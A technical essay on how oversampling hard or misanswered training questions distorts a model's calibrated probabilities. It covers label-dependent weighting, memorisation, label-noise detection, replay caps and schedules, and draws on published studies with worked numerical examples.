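Consider all the questions that look alike to the model, and let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the share of them whose correct answer is $y$. If the model is free to choose any probabilities for this group, the weighted loss is lowest at

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(x,y')\,\pi(y' \mid x)}.$$

If the weight depends only on the question, it is the same in every term and cancels, leaving $p^* = \pi$. For example, if a trainer draws every chemistry question three times as often, the ideal probabilities for chemistry do not change. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the general condition that, once the question is known, its chance of selection must not depend on its answer.

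When a model has too little capacity to fit every group of questions, even weights that depend only on the question affect the probabilities it learns. For example, if a straight line can't follow a curve, putting more weight on one stretch pulls the line towards that stretch and away from the others.

Oversampling hard questions breaks the condition, because the trainer finds them by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Selecting examples by their loss also breaks it, as does focal loss, which weights each example by a power of (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

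### When 80% of the answers are A

Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, of which 80% have answer A and 20% have answer B. Readers' votes on similar news comments are like this. Wrong entries in the answer key have the same effect. Ordinary training brings the probability of A to 0.8, which is calibrated. The model answers A every time, so the trainer marks the B questions as hard and draws them $r$ times as often. The average push on A's logit is then proportional to $0.8(1-p) - 0.2\,r\,p$, which is zero at

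$$p(A) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\,r}.$$

At $r = 2$ the learned probability is 0.67, and at $r = 4$ it is 0.50. Nothing about the questions has changed, and A is still right 80% of the time on new ones. The effect depends on how mixed the group is:

| Share with answer A | Learned at $r=2$ | Learned at $r=4$ | Model switches to B above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | $r=1.5$ |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | $r=4$ |
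| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 | $r=19$ |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $r=99$ |

Oversampling lowers the log-odds of the answer the model had favoured by $\log r$, whatever the model's starting confidence. In *Local case-control sampling*, Fithian and Hastie (2013) show more generally that, for two-answer problems, any selection that depends on the label shifts the log-odds by the log of the ratio between the two labels' chances of selection.

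A model that was already calibrated can only get worse from such a shift. An overconfident one might improve. Suppose that what the model has learned carries over to held-out questions with its log-odds doubled, so that a group with 80% A answers gets a confidence of 0.94. Oversampling during training then changes the held-out confidence as follows:

| Share with answer A | No oversampling | $r=2$ | $r=4$ |
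|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

For the middle group, $r = 2$ is exactly right and $r = 4$ makes the model badly underconfident. For the last group, $r = 2$ is too weak and $r = 4$ is about right. The first group is the worst case, since $r = 2$ makes the model answer B with confidence 0.64 when B is right only 40% of the time. No single value of $r$ suits all three groups, because the error here doubles the log-odds and oversampling only subtracts a constant. Dividing the logits by 2 would correct every group. The doubling is an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic, and real overconfidence may take another shape, but any fixed $r$ will fit some groups better than others.

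Repeated checks can also make the model's answer flip back and forth. Suppose $r = 5$ and the model trains long enough between checks to reach the ideal probabilities. The probability of A falls to 0.44, so the model now answers B. At the next check it gets the A questions wrong, and oversampling those by 5 raises the probability of A to 0.95. The model then answers A again, the B questions become hard again, and the cycle repeats. Its accuracy on the group alternates between 20% and 80%, and its confidence is wrong in both phases. Checking more often shrinks the swings but keeps the probability of A near 0.5. Keeping $r$ below 4 would prevent the flips in this group, but a more evenly split group would need a lower limit. If the minority answers are spread over several options, a larger $r$ is needed to change the model's answer. With 10% of the answers B and the other 10% split between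 C and D, B overtakes A only when $r$ is above 8.

The distortion disappears if the trainer repeats the whole group, including the A questions, because the weight then no longer depends on the answer. The model would get more practice on a difficult kind of question and keep its probability of 0.8, but it would lose any reduction in confidence the trainer had hoped to get from $r$.

### A sampling method that undoes its own distortion

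Statisticians have also long favoured surprising examples to save computation. Fithian and Hastie fit logistic regressions to datasets too large to use in full. A rough first model, the pilot, estimates the probability of each label, and the method keeps each example with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. Where the pilot gives A a probability of 0.8, the method keeps 20% of the A examples and 80% of the others. This 4 to 1 ratio is the same as $r = 4$. It makes each label in the reduced dataset close to a fair coin toss, which is when a label carries the most information.

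A model fitted to the reduced data would therefore give probabilities near 0.5 everywhere. Fithian and Hastie correct this by adding the pilot's log-odds back afterwards. If the logistic model has the right form and the pilot is good and comes from separate data, the corrected estimates have only twice the variance of a fit to the full dataset, however few examples remain. Focusing on surprising examples is thus an efficient way to learn if someone undoes the shift. The hard-question proposal has no such step because the shift is supposed to lower the model's confidence. Adding one would also be awkward because the shift depends on the model's answers when the trainer selected the questions, and those answers change during the run.

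The correction can fail if the model is too simple for the data. Fithian and Hastie give a hypothetical example of a rare disease. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for the tenth of people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else. A logistic regression without a term for this interaction, fitted to the whole population, estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When the same regression is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds by 0.44, even with the usual correction for the sampling. The conclusion reversed because the sampling gave people without a family history more weight in the fit. Similarly, oversampling by label can change what a limited model learns as well as how confident it is.

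### When the model memorises the answers

The 80/20 result assumes that the model can't separate the A questions from the B questions. A large network usually can, since no two questions have exactly the same wording. If each question has one correct answer and the model can learn each answer individually, the weighted loss is lowest when every correct answer has probability 1, whatever the weights.

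In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested how much weights matter in that situation. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect on that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random seeds. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the work, including tests with unequal class sizes, and also found that the effect of the weights faded during training.

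When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, the weights still had little influence, because the network memorised the flipped labels too. The model in the 80/20 example would also memorise the B questions if it trained on them for long enough.

The loss function explains why. For a question with two options and a margin $m$ (the correct answer's logit minus the other's), the loss is about $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is large. Multiplying it by a weight gives

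$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)},$$

so a weight of 4 has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\log 4$, or about 1.4. That matters when margins are around 2, but training keeps increasing them while the offset stays fixed. If each question had its own adjustable logit, a question with weight 4 would end up with a quarter of the remaining error probability, say 0.99 on the correct answer where an ordinary question has 0.96. Repetition would then have made the model more confident about its hard training questions, with both kinds still heading towards 1.

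When a linear model can separate its training data perfectly, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving a point a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it that many times, and that repeating a point doesn't move this boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that weights then affect only how fast gradient descent approaches the boundary. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. In the linear counterpart of the 80/20 example, where part of the data can't be separated, the weights keep determining the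 solution on that part however long training lasts.

The effect of the weights may therefore take longer to fade than most fine-tuning runs last. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning for this task usually lasts three or four epochs, but the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. Weights of 2 or 4 would presumably lose their effect sooner. Some training questions may stay inseparable in practice, like those that Xue and colleagues found still unlearned at convergence. Kimura and Hino wrote in 2024 that the behaviour of importance weighting in large language models was "not yet understood". Byrd and Lipton's results concern which class a model picks, so the effect on its confidence may fade at a different rate.

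Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the example weights' influence, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The penalty has to be strong enough to stop the model fitting its training data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves for a simplified, linearised network that once the training error falls below $\epsilon$, the reweighted model's predictions on new inputs differ from the ordinary model's by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues instead use a loss that falls as a power of the margin rather than exponentially, so the effect of a weight never becomes negligible. With reweighting, this loss beat cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy on image data. But its scores don't convert directly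 into probabilities as cross-entropy's do, so it is awkward for calibration.

Stopping early is simpler, and most fine-tuning runs do so anyway. The effect of oversampling depends on when the run stops. At an early checkpoint, confidence on ambiguous questions may be close to what the 80/20 formula predicts, while at a late one the model may have memorised the repeated questions. The hard set also changes during training, because once the model memorises a question, it gets it right, and the question returns to its ordinary frequency. The theorems assume fixed sampling weights, so they don't cover a changing hard set.

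### Class resampling in tree ensembles

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured calibration directly after changing the make-up of the training data, though for models very unlike language models. The study used two kinds of decision-tree ensemble, random forests and gradient boosting, on five tables of data with two classes. The common class outnumbered the rare one by between 1.9 and 70 to 1, and each resampling method brought the training data to an even balance. The averages over datasets, models and ten seeds were:

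| Training | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 |
| Rare examples repeated at random | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 |
| Synthetic rare examples added | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 |
| Common examples removed at random | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 |
| Loss weighted by class | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 |

The AUC here measures how well the models rank the rare class above the common one. Repeating rare examples, the closest match to oversampling, slightly improved AUC but slightly worsened calibration, so it would have looked like an improvement on AUC alone. Weighting the loss raised ECE about half as much as repetition did, even though the two methods have the same average gradient in ordinary network training.

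In the most imbalanced dataset, which had only 34 rare examples among 2,417, repeating the rare examples raised ECE only from 0.008 to 0.010. If the models had been unable to tell the two classes apart, balancing them would have raised the predicted probability of the rare class from 1.4% to 50% for every case. Deep trees can isolate individual training points, so the small change in ECE may reflect the same fading that Byrd and Lipton saw in neural networks, although Liu doesn't test that explanation.

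Removing common examples from the same dataset raised ECE to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny remaining training set, because a random balanced sample of the same size gave 0.397. But that sample also had equal classes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of changed class proportions. Byrd and Lipton saw a similar contrast between removal and weighting. Cutting down one class changed their networks' predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change.

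When resampling changes only the class proportions, a formula can reverse the damage. If the rare class has share $\pi_{\text{train}}$ in training and $\pi_{\text{test}}$ in use, the corrected probability is

$$p_{\text{corr}} = \frac{p\,u}{p\,u + (1-p)\,v}, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{test}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}, \quad v = \frac{1-\pi_{\text{test}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}.$$

This correction shifts the log-odds of every case by the same amount. Liu tried it on gradient-boosting models trained with synthetic examples, and it did not improve calibration (ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096). The synthetic examples lie between real ones, so they change the distribution of examples within the rare class as well as how common the class is. A single correction would probably also fail after hard-question oversampling, because the trainer chooses questions by the model's errors and the direction of the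 shift varies from question to question.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, and Liu warns that neural models may behave differently. In a multiple-choice test the letter A has no fixed meaning, so repeating hard questions needn't make any one answer more common overall. A pretrained language model also goes through only a few passes over its fine-tuning data, whereas a deep tree can fit its training data completely. Resampling by class raises the rare class's probability even where the model is already overconfident about it, while oversampling hard questions pushes against the model's current answers. Still, the study shows that changing the training mix can damage calibration while other measures improve.

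### Training stated confidence

When a model is trained to state its confidence, the label is instead $z$, which is 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and the model should report the probability that $z = 1$. Repeating questions the model got wrong makes $z = 0$ more common in training, so it lowers stated confidence by the same $\log r$ wherever the model can't tell those questions from the ones it gets right. Sampling new answers after selecting the questions removes the part of this shift that comes from chance, because the model will often correctly answer a question it got wrong by chance the first time.

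The opposite imbalance arises as a model improves. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to break long answers into separate factual claims and attach a confidence to each. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded correctness and calibration together:

$$R = \sum_k \bigl[z_k + 1 - (z_k - p_k)^2 - \epsilon\bigr],$$

where $p_k$ is the stated confidence in claim $k$ and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. As training went on, correct claims came to dominate, and the model learned to report high confidence almost everywhere. About 95% of its stated confidences exceeded 0.9.

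To counteract this, Liu and Wang replaced the squared error with a weighted Brier score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wBrier}} = \frac{\sum_k w(z_k)\,(p_k - z_k)^2}{\sum_k w(z_k)}, \qquad w(z) = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,\text{freq}(z)}},$$

where $\text{freq}(z)$ is how often label $z$ occurs in the current batch and $\beta = 0.999$. With 90 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, each wrong claim gets about 8.7 times the weight of a correct one, so the two labels have almost equal influence.

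This reweights by label, which distorts the ideal probabilities just as $r$ does. If the model can't tell the 100 claims apart, the calibrated confidence is 0.9, but the weighted score is best at $0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 \times 8.7)$, or about 0.51. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, the weighted version is therefore not a proper scoring rule. It can still help a model whose confidence is stuck near 1, provided training stops before the confidence falls too far.

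Liu and Wang compared several versions of the same starting model on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to elicit false claims.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Correctness and weighted Brier score | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Weighted Brier score alone | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
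| Pairs with corrected confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |

Adding the weights to the joint reward lowered ECE by 0.011 and left discrimination almost unchanged. A general lowering of confidence would produce this result, though such a small difference could also be noise between training runs. Liu and Wang attribute most of the remaining failure to the reinforcement learning method, which compares whole responses to the same prompt. Those responses differ mainly in how many claims are correct, which obscures the signal about confidence. The last row shows the result of training on pairs of responses that make the same claims, where the preferred response has confidences corrected to match the facts. This gave the table's best ranking of right claims above wrong ones, but also its worst ECE and Brier score.

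## Choosing which questions to repeat and how often

The choice of questions and the number of extra copies of each determine how much oversampling distorts a model's probabilities. The procedure proposed below combines steps from several related methods and has not been tested.

1. Score every training question with a model that hasn't memorised it.
2. Keep questions with wrong or ambiguous labels out of the replay set.
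3. Give each remaining question a weight that rises with its score, between fixed limits.
4. Cap the number of extra copies of any question per epoch.
5. Fill the rest of each batch with ordinary questions, drawn evenly from the whole training set.

### Three scores and what they miss

Marking answers right or wrong is the simplest score, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless guess. Sampling several answers per question gives a finer score and reduces the effect of luck. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a mathematics model for an Indian entrance exam, sampled four answers per question and grouped questions by how many were right. It used the groups to order training from easy to hard, not to oversample. It also trained only on the model's own correct answers, so a question with none right out of four provided no training example to repeat.

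A confident mistake and a guess spread over several wrong options can have the same loss. Loss can also hide a decisive error in a long answer, because trainers usually average it over tokens. If one wrong number in a 50-token solution has a loss of 5 and the other 49 tokens each have a loss of 0.02, the average is only 0.12.

Selecting confident errors best matches the method's purpose, but it misses overconfidence below the threshold. A model that is right half the time at 75% confidence is badly overconfident, yet none of those errors would meet an 80% cut-off. The rule also selects questions when the model is perfectly calibrated. Of 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, such a model gets 100 wrong, and all 100 count as confident errors. All three scores are calculated one question at a time, so none of them measures whether a group of answers is calibrated. A partial fix is to replay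 confident errors only from confidence ranges in which the model is overconfident on held-out questions.

### Scoring after the model has memorised the answers

Once a model has memorized its training set, trainers can no longer use its errors to identify hard questions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned image classifiers for 40 epochs. On one dataset with clean labels, a model's predictions differed from 8.8% of the training labels after two epochs and from 0.0% at the end, so a trainer looking for misclassified images at that point would have found none.

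In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train one model, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second model with those examples repeated. The aim is to improve results for groups where ordinary training gives poor accuracy. They stop training the first model early because a fully trained one might make no errors on the training examples. On a set of bird photographs, the second model's accuracy on the worst group was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and dropped when it trained for much less or much more.

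There are three other sources of scores:

- **A parent model.** An earlier version of the model scores the whole pool in one pass. This works only if the parent hasn't trained on those questions, and the current model may already have fixed some of the parent's mistakes.
- **The first exposure.** The trainer records each question's loss just before the model first learns from it. Training computes this loss anyway, so it costs nothing. But the model improves during the epoch, which makes the questions it meets early look harder. Ranking each question only against others from the same few hundred steps should remove most of that bias.
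- **Models trained on other folds.** The trainer splits the data into, say, four parts and trains four models, each without one part. Every question then gets a score from a model that never saw it. Each model trains on three quarters of the data, so the extra cost is three full runs of the same length.

Scoring questions with an early checkpoint of the same run is a compromise that takes little extra compute. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from problems that included some wrong sums. By step 4,000 they gave the true sum on nearly all the mislabelled problems, and they started to memorise the wrong sums only after step 5,000. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports the same order in small networks. With 20% of labels corrupted, they predicted the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples at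 epoch 5, but had memorised nearly all the wrong labels after 200 epochs. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that models learned noisy labels faster than clean ones on arithmetic tasks when every step used the full dataset. Fine-tuning uses small batches, so this result may not carry over, but it is a reason to inspect early scores before relying on them.

Outside scores help only if replay starts before the model memorises the hard questions. Suppose 100 hard questions each get two extra draws. If their correct answers have a probability of 0.3, the extra draws push up the correct logits by a total of 200 × 0.7 = 140, in the units used earlier. Once the model has memorised the answers and gives them a probability of 0.99, the total is 200 × 0.01 = 2. Fold scores would still identify the right questions, but repeating them would change almost nothing.

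### How a 5% label-error rate grows

A wrong label looks just like a mistake by the model. Suppose 500 of 10,000 four-option questions are mislabelled, each with one of its three wrong options chosen at random. If the scoring model hasn't trained on any of the questions and its true accuracy is $a$ on both kinds, it disagrees with the label on a fraction $1-a$ of the correctly labelled questions and $1-(1-a)/3$ of the mislabelled ones.

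| True accuracy of scoring model | Correctly labelled questions marked hard | Mislabelled questions marked hard | Mislabelled share of hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,800 | 433 | 10% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 467 | 20% |
| 90% | 950 | 483 | 34% |
| 97% | 285 | 495 | 63% |

If 5% of the dataset is mislabelled and the model is 90% accurate, mislabelled questions make up 34% of the hard set. If replay then fills a fifth of training, they make up about 11% of all training examples. Their share of the hard set grows as the model improves, because the model makes fewer real errors while the number of wrong labels stays the same.

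Selecting only confident errors raises the share of mislabelled questions further. Suppose the 90% model has a confidence above 0.8 on 80% of the questions it truly gets right and on 20% of those it truly gets wrong. The confident errors then include about 367 mislabelled questions and 190 correctly labelled ones, so about two thirds have wrong labels. These figures assume that mistakes in the key are random. If the model would make the same mistakes as the key, fewer of them will show up as disagreements. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a comparison in which wrong labels harmed fine-tuned language models more than grammatical or typing errors did, so mislabelled questions are bad ones to repeat.

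### Checking for wrong and ambiguous labels

One check follows a question through training instead of scoring it once. The area under the margin (AUM), which Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, include among the detectors they test, averages over $T$ checkpoints the gap between the probability of the given label and the highest probability among the other labels:

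$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(p_t(y \mid x) - \max_{c \ne y} p_t(c \mid x)\Bigr).$$

A hard but correctly labelled question might have margins of −0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.8 at four checkpoints, an average of 0.25. A mislabelled question might have margins of −0.9, −0.8, −0.2 and 0.8, an average of about −0.28. Both margins are 0.8 at the last checkpoint, so that checkpoint alone isn't enough to distinguish the two questions.

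Confident learning is another check that uses the fold models, and it flags labels that the out-of-fold probabilities contradict. When Li and colleagues ran it on 11 noisy image settings, an average of 85% of the labels it flagged were wrong. But on a clean dataset with 100 classes, it flagged 4.6% of the labels. At that rate, a trainer with 10,000 questions, 500 of them mislabeled, would flag about 437 correct labels and at most 500 wrong ones. The flagged labels that are correct probably belong to some of the hardest questions, which are the ones the trainer wants to repeat.

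Li and colleagues' own detector needs only the final model. For each example, it compares the gradient pattern under the given label with that under the closest alternative, and flags the example if the alternative's pattern fits its class better. On nine text settings where the models had largely memorised the wrong labels, it separated wrong labels from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.72, against 0.53 to 0.58 for other scores that used only the final model. It still works best early in training. On three text tasks with about 40% wrong labels, it flagged 40% to 47% of examples after one epoch, but usually 1% to 12% after memorisation.

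A trainer worried about overconfidence should also calibrate the scoring model before using it to check labels. In a toy example by Chibane and colleagues, one class made up 10% of the data and each class had five wrong labels. The ten examples that an uncalibrated detector rated most likely to be mislabeled all came from the rare class. After calibration on held-out data, the detector flagged examples from both classes. Calibration also improved detection on a benchmark of 19 text and tabular datasets.

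No automatic check fully separates hard questions from mislabelled ones. *Late Stopping* (2023) describes a method for keeping hard examples while removing mislabelled ones, but reports that the method can't completely distinguish rare patterns from wrong labels. It is therefore worth having two people answer 50 questions from the replay set without seeing the key. If they find 17 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 34%, with a standard error of about 7 points, and the set needs cleaning before anyone repeats it.

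When both people agree on an answer that differs from the key, the trainer can correct the key. When they disagree, the question is probably ambiguous and should stay in training at its ordinary frequency, because deleting it can damage calibration. In the earlier group where 80% of the answers are A, a detector would tend to flag the B questions. If those were deleted, every remaining answer would be A, and training would push the probability of A from 0.8 towards 1.

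### Weights in Operon-S1

*Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with most of these steps. The system makes routine decisions for an AI biology research agent, such as identifying the kind of error a failed command produced. Its model, LAYA, has 322 million parameters and chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. LAYA's training labels come from how each question was built, from an automatic verifier or from running code, which avoids much of the label noise described above.

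In each round, the parent version scores the pool of training questions. The parent in the first round was a public checkpoint that hadn't trained on them. Question $i$ then gets the weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{\min(\ell_i, 5)}{5}\right)\bigl(1 + \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong, with confidence} \ge 0.6]\bigr),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the parent's loss on the question. The first bracket runs from 0.5 to 1 as the loss rises from 0 to 5, and higher losses count as 5. The second bracket doubles the weight of confident errors. A confidently wrong question with a loss of 5 gets (0.5 + 0.5) × 2 = 2. A correctly answered question with a loss of 0.05 gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. These are close to the extremes, so no question can have more than four times the weight of another.

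Here are the weights for the four invented questions used earlier to compare definitions of "hard":

| Question | Answer | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, confidence 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 2 | wrong, confidence 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 3 | wrong, confidence 0.34 | 3.91 | 0.89 |
| 4 | wrong, confidence 0.95 | 3.91 | 1.78 |

The formula treats question 2, a near miss, almost the same as question 1, which the parent got right. It mostly emphasises confident errors, so with noisier labels it would also favour mislabelled questions.

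In the first round, Hou and colleagues had about 12,400 training rows and a budget of 2,500, which they divided among six types of question. Within each type, they gave each row a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and selected the rows with the largest values of $u_i^{1/w_i}$, where $w_i$ is the row's weight. This draws rows without replacement, so the weights affect which rows enter the training set but not how often each appears. They trained for three epochs, and trained a control in the same way on a random subset with the same number of rows of each type.

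Drawing without replacement also makes the weights less effective as the draw gets larger. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are hard and have weight 2, while the rest have weight 0.505. A very small draw would contain about 31% hard questions. A draw of 200 would contain about 26%, a draw of 500 about 18%, and a draw of all 1,000 the original 10%. A trainer who wants to keep the full dataset has to repeat questions to change the mix.

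A new version replaces its parent only if it passes a set of acceptance checks on separate questions. On every question type where simple rules score no more than 95%, three conditions apply:

- The lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy gain over the parent must be above zero.
- Its ECE must be at most 0.10 before temperature scaling.
- Its accuracy must beat the simple rules, the most common answer and the random-subset control.

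To qualify, a version must also be tested on at least 200 rows of each question type, lose no more than one point of accuracy on any type, and not give one answer far too often. Hou and colleagues also fit a temperature for each question type, but a version must pass without temperature scaling.

The first trained version improved on the public checkpoint on all six question types. Accuracy on error classes rose from 0.43 to 0.91, and ECE was at most 0.08 on each type. Ordinary training on the same kind of data could have achieved much of this. Hou and colleagues don't give the verdicts of the acceptance checks. They also don't report the accuracy or ECE of the random-subset control, so whether the selection improved calibration is unknown. Only one result isolates the effect of the selection. When they asked multiple-choice questions again with the options in a different order, the version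 trained on selected rows changed 5.6% of its answers (95% interval 4.2% to 7.5%), and the version trained on a random subset changed 11.3% (9.3% to 13.8%). This is good evidence that the selection made answers more stable, at least for the one random seed they used.

### Caps and the replay share

A fixed replay share becomes risky as the hard set shrinks, because each remaining question is repeated more often. Suppose an epoch has 1,000 draws and 20% of them are replays. Each hard question is replayed twice if there are 100 of them, but ten times if only 20 remain. The model will quickly memorise those 20, many of which may be mislabelled.

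A cap of two replayed copies per question per epoch prevents this. With 20 hard questions, replay falls to 40 draws, or 4% of the epoch, and ordinary questions fill the other 960. With a cap of $c$ copies and a replay share of $\rho$, a hard question comes up

$$r = 1 + \frac{c}{1-\rho}$$

times as often as any other. For $c = 2$, that is 3.5 times at a share of 20% and 3.1 times at 4%. Both are below 4, the point at which the 80/20 group would lose its majority answer. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023), which uses Just Train Twice for comparison, reports tuning the repetition factor over 2, 4 and 8 on one dataset and only over 2 and 4 on two others. In that method the factor is the same for every wrongly answered example, whatever its loss.

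The ordinary questions should come from the whole training set, both hard and easy. Drawing them only from questions the model already answers correctly would add more of the data that Wang and colleagues linked to inflated confidence.

### Surprise-based replay in SuRe

The best measurements of how selection and replay share interact come from work on forgetting rather than calibration. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) trained T5, an older language model, on a sequence of classification tasks and tried to preserve its accuracy on the earlier ones. Their method stores the examples with the highest average loss per token and mixes them into later batches. By default, the store holds 2% of the data, split equally among the tasks.

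The table shows final accuracy over 15 tasks with a store of 300 examples. Both methods give each task the same quota and fill the store after training on each task. Each figure is the average over three runs in each of three task orders.

| New examples per replayed one | Replay share | Random examples | Most surprising examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
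| 8 | 11% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 6% | 66.6% | 68.4% |

Choosing surprising examples helped by 0.7 to 1.7 points, while raising the replay share from 6% to 33% helped by about six points. Selection mattered more when replay was scarce, but with only 150 stored examples, random selection was slightly better (71.5% against 71.4%). A large replay share is useful here because the earlier tasks would otherwise disappear from training. A single fine-tuning run already repeats every question each epoch, so these figures don't justify giving hard questions a one-third share.

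In another test, Hazard and colleagues measured surprise only on the answer label instead of on the whole sequence, and accuracy over the 15 tasks fell from 72.1% to 61.2%. They think the store filled up with examples from the few most surprising classes and left others out. Selecting hard questions could have the same effect, because their scores also depend only on the answer. For instance, if a model favours option A, most of its errors will be on questions where the answer is B, C or D. Quotas by topic and by correct answer would limit this imbalance.

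Refreshing the scores too often also seems to hurt. Liu and colleagues tried recomputing the error set on the bird photographs while the second model trained. Accuracy on the worst group was 77.1% when they recomputed the set every 10 epochs, 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50, and 86.7% when they left it unchanged. They also replaced each example in the fixed error set with a random one from the same group, such as another waterbird photographed on land, and accuracy on the worst group fell only to 86%. If language models behave similarly, a trainer could use the hard questions to find weak topics and then replay other questions on those topics. That would spread the repeats over more questions, slow their memorisation, and keep the share of wrong labels in replay close to the share in the dataset.

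## Deciding when replay starts and stops

Oversampling can make a model underconfident if it starts while the model is still calibrated, and it has little effect once the model has memorised the answers. Replay should start after overconfidence appears on held-out questions but before the model has memorised the hard training questions. In some runs, the model may memorise them before overconfidence appears, which leaves no good time to start.

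### Four schedules

| Schedule | Signal it needs | Speed of reaction | Cost beyond the replayed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of every batch | none | doesn't react | none |
| Fixed intervals | step count | doesn't react, and new overconfidence may have to wait a full interval | new scores, if the trainer updates the hard set each time |
| Late start | a starting step, usually from a pilot run | doesn't react to the current run | the pilot run |
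| Gate | confidence and accuracy on held-out questions | at the next checkpoint | a pass over the held-out questions at each checkpoint |

Running a question through the model takes about a third of the compute of training on it. In an epoch of 10,000 questions, two checks of 2,000 held-out questions each would add about 13% to the training compute. Checks with free-form answers take more compute because the model has to write the answers out.

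Constant replay is the simplest schedule, and it has worked well against forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters on English text and then on Spanish. Mixing English into the Spanish batches let the models train at a high learning rate without the forgetting that high rates otherwise cause. The drawback for calibration is that a constant share of hard questions lowers confidence even when the model isn't overconfident.

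Fixed intervals have the same drawback, and a model can also change much more in a hundred steps early in training than in a hundred later ones. *FOREVER* (2026) therefore adds up how much the model changes at each step and starts replay when the total reaches preset thresholds. This spaces the replay rounds more sensibly, but a large change in the model doesn't necessarily worsen its calibration.

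Starting replay late avoids disturbing the early phase of training, when the model is still calibrated, but the right starting step is hard to know in advance. Xie and colleagues used validation sets to choose the epoch for their early model. A starting step chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

The best evidence for using a signal to set the replay share comes from work on forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained general models further on legal or German text while trying to preserve the models' existing knowledge. Their method scores each candidate text by how much the current model's loss on it exceeds a reference model's loss, then trains on the highest-scoring texts. For old text, the reference is the original model, so every replay score starts at zero and rises only as the model forgets. Replay was absent at first and grew to between 19% and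 32% of each batch.

On legal text, letting old and new texts compete for places in training cut forgetting by 43% compared with a constant 10% replay share, and the model learned the new material equally well. This adaptive method still reduced forgetting substantially in a separate comparison that held the average replay share equal. However, a well-chosen constant share came close. When a 9-billion-parameter model learned German, constant 32% replay led to slightly less forgetting than the adaptive method (a rise in general loss of 0.019 against 0.028) but slightly worse German. The adaptive method's main advantage is that it avoids a search for the right share, but it requires training a reference model on the new text and then scoring twice as many candidates as the model trains on.

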